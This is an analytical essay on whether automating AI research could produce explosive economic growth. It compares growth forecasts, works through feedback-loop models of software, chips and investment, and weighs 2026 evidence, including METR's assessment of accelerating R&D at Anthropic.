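Published forecasts range from almost no effect to an economy that doubles every year. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, while the investment firm ARK Invest considers 7 percent growth plausible. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18 percent a year. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30 percent or more is possible within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Elon Musk endorsed that advice,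 but he guesses that US growth will rise only from 2 percent to 4 percent next year, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. That might explain why a forecast is popular, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. The better forecasts rest on economic arguments that need an answer.

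Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons AI could speed up growth tenfold. AI workers could restart Kremer's loop between population and ideas. Their numbers could also grow very fast. And if machines take over many tasks in a short period, output jumps during that period. After weighing nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, they conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Moll and Imas could accept this modest conclusion, because they dispute how likely explosive growth is within 15 years, not whether it is possible.

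Over a short period, the third ground is the strongest reply to the bottleneck argument. Suppose AI can do 5 percent of the economy's work at almost no cost, and 50 percent four years later. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy's maximum output rises from about 1.05 times its original level to twice that level. That is growth of about 17 percent a year, even if every displaced worker stays idle. This growth stops when AI runs out of new tasks, so sustaining it would require machines to do physical work as well.

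More detailed models give similar results. In GATE, a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. World Commerce Review also finds that sufficiently fast automation can outweigh bottlenecks, but that output may take decades to take off if the feedback is barely strong enough. The elasticity thus limits how far a given set of automated tasks can raise output, while the speed of automation determines how fast output can grow in the meantime. The models do not predict how quickly hospitals, builders and governments will automate their work.

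RAND, an American research institute, used simulations to compare a world in which autonomous AI can fully replace human workers with one in which AI only assists them. Autonomy added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, but the median was 2.6, because a minority of runs with very fast growth pulled the average up. RAND presents these results as an upper bound, since the simulations assume that developers make such systems safe and deploy them successfully. The results suggest that very capable AI is compatible with growth of the size Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

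The case against sustained double-digit growth by the late 2030s is good but not conclusive. Firms have been slow to adopt AI, and gains in one task have shrunk before reaching the customer, but this evidence comes from systems that still need people for most work. A few years of very rapid automation could produce double-digit growth even with strong bottlenecks.

### Which claims this view refutes

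If machine intelligence exploded while output grew by 4 or 5 percent a year, growth in intelligence and growth in output could not be the same process. The consequence claim, that an intelligence explosion leads to an economic one, would also fail, at least for those years. Moll and Imas make no argument about the economy in 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with an economic explosion after a long delay.

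If this view is right, the input claim would be only partly true. AI companies might have needed explosive growth in chips and power, and obtained it by taking a larger share of what the economy already produced. But they could not have needed explosive growth in total output, because it would not have happened. The background claim, that some working economy has to exist, would be unaffected.

However, the arguments for this view assume that machine intelligence soars and explain why output might not follow. They do not show that such an intelligence explosion can happen. If the input claim is true in its stronger form, the bottlenecks that keep output from exploding would eventually keep machine intelligence from exploding too. AI research also needs scarce compute for experiments. Anyone who uses the bottleneck formula to explain why a thousandfold gain in intelligence barely doubles output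 has to explain why it would not limit progress in AI research in the same way.

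## A model with both feedback loops

The condition that *r* must be above 1 applies when the stock of chips is fixed, as in Eth and Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In practice, better software may also lead to more chips, because AI companies can sell what it produces and spend some of the income on hardware. A small change to the equation for software progress accounts for this.

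Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies compute by 2^*e*. If *e* is 0, compute stays fixed, and if *e* is 1, it doubles whenever software does. Compute *C* is then proportional to *S*^*e*, so the growth rate of software, which was proportional to (*S* × *C*)^*a* / *S*^*b*, becomes proportional to *S*^(*a*(1 + *e*) − *b*). It rises as software improves if *a*(1 + *e*) is larger than *b*, and dividing both sides by *b* gives

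*r* × (1 + *e*) > 1

With *r* at 0.8, software growth keeps accelerating if *e* is above 0.25, which means that each doubling of software brings more than about 19 percent more compute (2^0.25 is about 1.19). With *r* at 0.9 the threshold is 8 percent, and with *r* at 0.5 compute has to more than double. Growth accelerates because faster software progress also makes compute grow faster. If compute grew at a constant rate for some unrelated reason, the growth rate of software would eventually level off.

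The condition gives three regions. If *r* is above 1, software runs away even when *e* is 0, so an intelligence explosion needs no economic growth. People who expect a software-only explosion think we are in this region. If *r* is 1 or less but *r* × (1 + *e*) is above 1, software runs away only because its improvements bring in enough extra compute. When companies have to pay for that compute out of growing output, the explosion needs the economic loop and the input claim is correct. If *r* × (1 + *e*) is 1 or less, there is no explosion, though software may keep improving. Thorstad's evidence that research keeps getting harder supports the view that we are in this last region.

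Moll and Imas's view doesn't correspond to a region of its own, because it is about output. But it matters for *e*. If bottlenecks keep output from responding to better software, better software generates little money for extra chips, and an explosion that depends on the economic loop becomes less likely.

Being just over the boundary may make little practical difference. If *r* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5, and each doubling of software brings 25 percent more compute, the pace of progress doubles only after about 35 doublings of software. Forethought's midpoint estimate is that about 40 are possible in total. If compute instead doubles each time software does, the pace doubles after three or four software doublings.

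### The sectors and the loops

The value of *e* depends on where the extra compute comes from. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, addresses this with a model of a whole economy. Anton Korinek has since joined Anthropic's institute. The paper starts from a standard growth model in which ideas get harder to find, then links several fields of research so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

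*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides for a talk by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), had already set out the equations of a four-sector version of the model. In this version, AI labour is the product of software efficiency, the number of chips and the quality of each chip, and all four sectors contribute to it.

| Sector | What it produces | How this adds to AI labour |
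|---|---|---|
| Software research | Better algorithms | The same chips do more work |
| Chip research | Better chip designs | The same money buys more computing |
| General research | Better technology for everything else | Output rises and pays for more chips |
| Production | Goods and services | Part of output pays for chips |

In each sector, AI does a share *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. The sector's effective labour is human labour to the power 1 − *f*, multiplied by AI labour to the power *f*. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labour raises effective labour by 58 percent.

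The technological loop runs through the research sectors. Better software means more AI labour, which finds further improvements in both software and chips. Better chips then provide more AI labour for software research.

In the economic loop, AI workers help to produce goods and services, and a fixed share of the income from sales is invested in more chips and other capital, which produce more output. An economy without AI workers also has this loop, because people invest part of what they earn, but scarce human labour keeps it weak. AI workers remove this limit, as machine workers did in Hanson's model.

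### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues derive a single condition from these equations. Let *r*_S, *r*_H and *r*_A be the returns to research on software, chips (hardware) and general technology, each defined as *r* was for software alone. With labour earning 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, as in the slides, growth becomes explosive if

*f*_S × *r*_S + *f*_H × *r*_H + *f*_A × *r*_A / 0.6 + *f*_Y > 1

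where *f*_Y is the share of production tasks that AI does.

The sum measures the effects of a 1 percent rise in AI labour. Software improves by *f*_S × *r*_S percent and chips by *f*_H × *r*_H percent, and both gains feed back into AI labour. General technology improves by *f*_A × *r*_A percent, which raises output. The economy then invests part of the extra output in capital, which raises output by a further 0.4 times as much, then 0.16 times, and so on, so the total gain is 1/0.6 times the original. The same multiplier applies in production, but labour's weight of 0.6 cancels it, leaving *f*_Y.

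A sum of 0.6 therefore means a 1 percent rise in AI labour leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. At a sum of 0.9, the total is 10 percent. Once the sum passes 1, each round is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

Only three kinds of information enter the condition, namely labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. For returns, the slides use 0.32 for general technology and 5 for chips. The figure for chips reflects the history of Moore's law. For software they cite 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software, and round the value to 1. The condition becomes approximately

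*f*_S + 5 × *f*_H + 0.5 × *f*_A + *f*_Y > 1

The weights add up to 7.5, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.5, or about 13 percent. The World Commerce Review article gives the same 13 percent for its 2026 calibration, but its weights must differ somewhat, because it counts a task in chip research about ten times as much as one in production, while the slides count it five times as much.

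They also report that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In the slides' version, 8 percent automation gives a sum of 0.6, which explains why the growth rate only doubles at that level but becomes explosive with another five percentage points of automation.

The 13 percent figure is low partly because the model gives AI labour the same weight however abundant it becomes, so tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. With bottlenecks, that weight would shrink as AI labour grew, and the sum could fall back below 1. The authors call this "endogenous dampening" and consider it important, though fast enough automation of new tasks can offset it. The 13 percent figure is therefore better read as a result about the strength of the loops than as a forecast of when growth will take off.

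### Switching the loops off

Holding spending on chips constant switches off the economic loop. Higher output then no longer adds to AI labour, so the terms for production and general research drop out. Chip research stays in the loop because companies still replace old chips with better ones. If no new chips are allowed, the chip research term also drops out and only software research remains.

The table applies the slides' rounded weights to an economy in which AI does the same share *f* of tasks in every sector still in the loop.

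| What remains switched on | Sum | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both loops | 7.5 × *f* | 13% |
| Technological loop, with constant spending on chips | 6 × *f* | 17% |
| Software research, with no new chips | *f* | 100% |
| Economic loop, with no AI in research | *f* | 100% |

In the last two rows, the sum only just reaches 1. The outcome for software therefore depends on whether *r*_S is slightly above or slightly below 1. Fully automating production gives steady growth, possibly at a high rate, which accelerates only if technology also improves. Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise find, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that machines able to copy themselves would greatly raise growth even if research were not automated.

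Switching off the economic loop raises the threshold only from 13 to 17 percent. Taking AI out of chip research while keeping everything else raises it to 40 percent. On these numbers, an explosion depends much more on AI's contribution to chip research than on growing spending on chips.

That conclusion depends on the value of 5 for returns to chip research, which extrapolates Moore's law into a period when transistors are approaching physical limits. The equations in the slides also leave out much of the expense of research. They treat researchers' labour, human or artificial, as the only input that can grow, and do not separately include experiments or the increasingly costly factories that make new designs. If the returns were 1 instead of 5, the economic loop would matter a great deal, lowering the threshold from 50 percent to 29 percent.

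Davidson and colleagues also simulate less even automation, in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. In this simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years. The next table applies the slides' weights to this case and varies the returns to software research. Growth is explosive wherever the sum is above 1.

| Returns to software research | No new chips | Constant spending on better chips | Growing output buys more chips |
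|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| 0.825 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the first row, software improvements alone are enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In the second, the explosion also requires better chips, which companies can buy without spending more each year. In the third, it requires economic growth. In the fourth, there is no explosion with or without economic growth.

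In this example, explosive growth in machine intelligence requires economic growth only in a narrow range, when *r*_S is between about 0.68 and 0.75. The width of this range is the combined weight of production and general research, so it grows as AI does more of the economy's ordinary work. If AI did 20 percent of production tasks instead of 5, the range would run from about 0.53 to 0.75. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2 is well above these values, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 extends below them.

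A similar calculation shows how many production tasks AI would have to do to reach the 19 percent in the simpler condition. Suppose that *r*_S is 0.8, AI does all software research, and outside software it works only in production. AI then has to do 20 percent of production tasks to bring the sum to 1. At that level, each doubling of software raises output by 19 percent, and compute rises with it. If AI did only 5 percent of production tasks, a doubling of software would bring less than 4 percent more compute, which is far too little. The economic loop can therefore make up for weak returns to software research only if AI is already at work in much of the economy.

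This holds when AI takes a constant share of output, as the slides assume, but not while that share is rising.

In a less mathematical paper based on Halperin and Houlden's work, Davidson and colleagues estimated the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Their estimates were about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The figure for production is high even though full automation only just reaches the threshold in the four-sector model, because at that point any further improvement in technology, even by human researchers, would make growth accelerate.

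### From an intelligence explosion to an economic one

The three regions concern what an intelligence explosion needs, but the 2025 slides also address what it would cause. In the simplest case, technology, *A*, improves itself at a rate proportional to *A*^(1 + φ), and output is proportional to *A*^γ while labour stays constant. Davidson and colleagues show that if γ is above zero, any form of intelligence explosion causes an economic explosion of the same form.

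Output's growth rate is always γ times that of *A*, so if one rate keeps rising, the other does too. If *A* reaches infinity on a certain date, output reaches infinity on the same date. When γ is 1, output is proportional to *A*, which is close to the view that intelligence and output grow as one process.

The result concerns the shape of the two curves, which can still differ greatly in size. Suppose *A* is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches infinity. Between ten years and about four days before that date, *A* rises a thousandfold, while output only doubles if γ is 0.1. Since the real process would presumably stop before reaching infinity, people might see an enormous rise in machine intelligence alongside an economic explosion "of the same form" that amounts to one doubling of output in ten years.

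The result also depends on γ staying the same however large *A* becomes. Economists often use power functions because they are easy to work with, but these functions have no ceiling. In the bottleneck formula used earlier to explain Moll and Imas's view, the equivalent of γ starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as thinking becomes abundant, so machine intelligence could go to infinity on a definite date without output ever doubling. The result therefore does not refute Moll and Imas.

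A further assumption is that the technology that improves itself also produces output. The four-sector version separates the two, so software affects output only through the tasks that AI does outside software research. If AI does none of those tasks, software could improve without limit and output would not change. If AI does 5 percent of production tasks, a millionfold improvement in software on a fixed stock of chips and other capital raises output by about half. By this account, whether an intelligence explosion spreads to the economy depends on how widely firms use AI and how far its work can substitute for other scarce inputs.

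### Models with fewer loops

Economists and computer scientists had built simpler models that contain some of the same loops.

| Model | Better software or knowledge speeds up research | Better chips add AI labour | Growing output pays for more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and knowledge, in Sandberg | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solomonoff's model, in Sandberg | No | Yes | No |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Yes | No | No |
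| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the model of capital and knowledge in Sandberg's survey, a fixed number of people produce goods and do research without AI, using capital for both. New knowledge appears at a rate proportional to existing knowledge to the power θ and to research capital to the power β. More knowledge raises output, and people invest a constant share of output in more capital.

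Growth reaches infinity in finite time if θ + β is above 1. The same three regions appear here. If θ is above 1, knowledge grows explosively even with a fixed stock of capital. If θ is 1 or less but θ + β is above 1, the explosion needs the economic loop. For example, with θ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, neither knowledge nor capital could produce an explosion alone, but together they do. If θ + β is 1 or less, there is no explosion.

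Real economies seem to be far from this threshold without AI workers. The 2025 slides include estimates for the standard growth model, in which people do all the work. Converted to Sandberg's terms, the estimates are about −1 for θ and 0.1 for β, which sum to about −0.9. Both loops already exist in such an economy, but ideas get harder to find much faster than extra capital can offset. Automation changes this by shifting work from a limited number of people to machines, which investment can multiply.

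In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built a model that leaves out the economic feedback loop. As Sandberg describes it, a constant annual budget buys computers that do research alongside human computer scientists. The computing that a dollar buys doubles every four years at first, and the doubling time shrinks in proportion as the research community grows. The model reaches infinity in under five years if spending initially adds computers equivalent to all the human computer scientists each year, and in a little over 21 years if it adds only a hundredth as much.

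Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. This is an early example of an intelligence explosion on a constant budget, but Solomonoff assumed that improvements in computing never get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues allow for them getting harder to find, so the size of the returns matters a great deal in their model.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes only the software loop. It holds compute constant because it assumes that software efficiency would grow much faster, and it does not model output or investment. Leaving out the other loops is reasonable if *r* is above 1, but if *r* is below 1, those loops could be what makes an explosion possible.

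The continuous equations in the other models let an improvement in AI start speeding up research immediately. This paper allows for the delay between rounds, and describes an explosion that might pass through several phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly constant percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and each round of improvement gets shorter, so growth is superexponential.
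3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and growth settles at a high but constant percentage rate.
4. AI approaches some limit on its ability or efficiency, and progress levels off.

How much compute must grow affects how long the superexponential phase can last. If *r* is above 1, a round may take only as long as improving and training a model. If the explosion needs the economic loop, each round also includes selling AI services, investing the proceeds and installing new chips. Rounds would then stop getting shorter much earlier, perhaps while they still took many months. One simulation reaches a singularity within six years, but real delays would slow growth before it became infinite.

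The paper also warns against reading too much into returns measured over a short period. Whether growth would go to infinity depends on returns over the whole process, and these may rise or fall. A sum of 1.1 would be evidence that growth was accelerating at the time, but the economy could drop below the threshold after a few doublings if returns fell as the easier discoveries ran out. An economy that started at 0.9 could also rise above the threshold if AI took over more tasks.

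## Whether AI research pays back enough to sustain itself

With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1. In 2026, several researchers used recent data to examine whether AI research meets this condition. One puts it almost exactly at the threshold, while another thinks the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to meet it. Outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that progress there was about twice as fast as before.

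### Capability and efficiency

Most earlier estimates of *r* add up all research effort in a single unit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. It would also mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a brilliant one.

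Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, therefore follows two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work on those tasks a given amount of compute gets done. Chips and human researchers stay fixed in his model, and slow progress on one kind of task holds back the rest. If efficiency improves but AI can do few new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If AI can do more tasks but efficiency doesn't improve, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and its supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion therefore needs both quantities to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits overall progress.

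This gives two conditions, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

The first is *r*, applied mainly to the cost of running models rather than training them. The second is easier to meet when σ is high, because cheap AI labour can then partly make up for the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates both from six inputs. The growth rates in the table are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

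| Input | Central value | Range | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) | 0.42 to 2.02 | Compute needed for a fixed test score, pooled with three estimates from training |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 a year (2.4-fold) | 0.64 to 1.15 | Staff numbers at AI companies |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 a year (6.9-fold) | 1.57 to 2.36 | Tests of how long a task models can complete |
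| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | A published split between software and compute |
| Task-length index | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Human completion times on 96 tasks |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation |

His main evidence on efficiency comes from the prices of models that anyone can download and run. Adjusted for better hardware, these prices imply that the compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science falls by about 69 percent a year. This figure is based on only a few models over a short period, so he combines it with estimates based on training, which show slower progress. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 then gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

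Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the spread of task lengths, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. If people did half of all research work today, they would do 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two.

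To isolate the effect of software, he counts only 46 percent of the horizon's growth. The human-only share then shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year. The condition requires only 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.34. Dividing the first rate by the second gives capability returns of roughly 3.5.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The growth rate of efficiency affects the result most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

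The result for capability is also less secure than the central estimate suggests, since the median across the draws is only about 2. The median is lower because the ranges for σ and the task-length index extend further below their central values than above them.

Even if the central estimate is right, acceleration would be gentle. With efficiency returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the pace of progress by about 5 percent. The pace would double only after about 14 such doublings, by which time software would be about 40,000 times more efficient. A much faster explosion would need returns nearer the top of his range.

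The main weakness of the estimate is that the only compute it includes is the compute used to run AI researchers. Tadepalli says his model cannot represent a shortage of chips for experiments.

### Evidence that the loop is too weak

Tom Cunningham and others judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were still too weak to sustain acceleration but getting stronger. They too distinguish capability from efficiency. Tadepalli says they focus on measuring overall responses, whereas he derives the responses from a model of individual tasks. He says his approach needs more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. A response estimated this year may be too low for next year if AI takes over more tasks in between. Their judgement is therefore good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but weaker evidence about whether one will begin.

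Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. If a loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, this one now has a strength of about 0.1 to 0.2. A 10 percent improvement in AI would then lead to a further 1 to 2 percent, and all later rounds together would add only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain.

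Naam supports his scepticism with OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Their 80 percent horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026 and similar in July alone. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had an 80 percent horizon of three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain fully.

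OpenAI's records are valuable because they come from real work. But people tend to give better models harder jobs, so the success rate could stay flat while the models improved. A researcher may also step in to save time when the model would eventually have finished. And a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still speed up the person helping it. The records are therefore stronger evidence that AI cannot yet run research alone than that it adds little to research.

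Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. As with the rising cost of chip research, this rules out an explosion only if the cost rises fast enough. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 78 percent more research effort than the one before. But the previous doubling has given the company twice as many AI researchers, so the work takes about 11 percent less time if they don't duplicate one another's efforts. If *r* is 0.8, the effort rises by 138 percent, so each doubling takes longer than the last even with twice as many researchers.

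### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a working AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, including training compute, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

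METR had not expected a large acceleration. It reasoned that because research gets harder and progress has depended on growing compute, other inputs would have to increase remarkably to produce one. In Tadepalli's figures, staff grows 2.4-fold a year while efficiency grows 2.5-fold. If returns stayed the same and test scores tracked efficiency, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would require research labour to grow about fivefold a year. AI would have to supply another doubling every year on top of the hiring.

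METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against an explanation Todd considered in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he suggested that Mythos might reflect an unusually large rise in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. He also thought that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

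But METR did not find that progress had accelerated on a fixed stock of chips.

Training compute could keep growing at its old rate while progress sped up. Under those conditions, the earlier equation allows software growth to rise for a time before it levels off, even if *r* is 0.8. Running AI assistants also takes chips, and Anthropic could have moved some from serving customers to its own research without training compute growing any faster. In that case, the reallocated chips would account for part of the speed-up. METR's result is therefore consistent with a software-only explosion, an explosion that needs more resources, or an acceleration that will fade.

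METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of the figure and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI helps mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

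Other evidence supports that caution. When Anthropic earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR thinks reported speedups tend to exceed gains in value, partly because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. For example, a researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take has not learned ten times as much.

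The estimate of 1.9 also depends on how the scores are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR offers two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

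The measured acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the change in trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's own scores up to Mythos Preview and reports that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5. Placing the break elsewhere gives a factor of 4.28. A few very good models at the end of a series can greatly change its slope.

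METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's team had some disagreements about what the evidence meant, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

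Even so, the study is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, though much weaker evidence that the process could sustain itself. Suppose AI assistance doubled the pace once and then stopped improving, while staff and chips stayed the same. With *b* at 0.5, as in the earlier example, two more doublings of software would make further improvements hard enough to bring the pace back to where it began. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement made AI so much better at research that it more than offset the added difficulty.

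### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic tracks how much of its research Claude does. Tadepalli writes that Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Naam notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the work in Anthropic's chart, but does none of it entirely on its own.

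These figures show rapid change in how researchers work, but they do not directly measure the rate of progress. Claude might save little time while leading a quarter of the work if people had to check all of it, and it might save a lot of time without leading any of the work if it wrote most of the code. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders cannot recalculate them or use the task list to test Tadepalli's estimate.

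Anthropic stated in September 2026 that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. This can be true alongside METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled by October, because AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain rather than all of it. If progress runs at 1.9 times its former rate, the gain is 0.9 and AI's share of it is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the former rate. The total would have to reach 2.25 times before AI alone accounted for a doubling. METR's confidence interval extends beyond 2.25, so its evidence does not rule out a doubling due to AI.

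The statements also concern slightly different periods. METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released, which Infobae reports is why METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 times in Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5. Because METR attributes much of the late-2025 acceleration to other causes, AI may have had a large effect for only part of the year, which could be too short to call the speed-up sustained.

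METR still disputes parts of Anthropic's account. In May, it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the August edition that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

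Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he defends the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up could help others go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

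### Why the estimates diverge

| Source | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance, compared with staff growth | Returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |
| Tadepalli, capability | Length of tasks that AI can do, compared with staff growth | Returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) |
| Cunningham and others | Strength of the feedback loops | Too weak so far, but strengthening |
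| Naam | Strength of the self-improvement loop | Five to ten times too weak |
| Garicano and Imas | Cost of each unit of progress | Rising |
| METR | Growth in Anthropic's test scores, compared with its earlier growth | 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic | Share of research work that Claude leads | 26 percent in August, under 1 percent in February |

Part of the divergence comes from the index used to measure progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI could not yet do much research at that point, so a faster rise does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI also compared four measures and found acceleration in three. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts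 and no outside tools, showed none, and Epoch AI suggests that companies may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions. An index can therefore rise faster because companies have made their models better at what it tests.

The choice of index could reverse Tadepalli's result on capability. At his central values, the condition still holds if the time horizon for real research grows about a third as fast as the horizon on METR's tests. But OpenAI's records show little growth over seven months. If AI capability were really growing that slowly, people would remain the bottleneck and the condition would fail. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't establish that trend, but they are a reason to doubt that capability is as far above the threshold as 3.45 implies.

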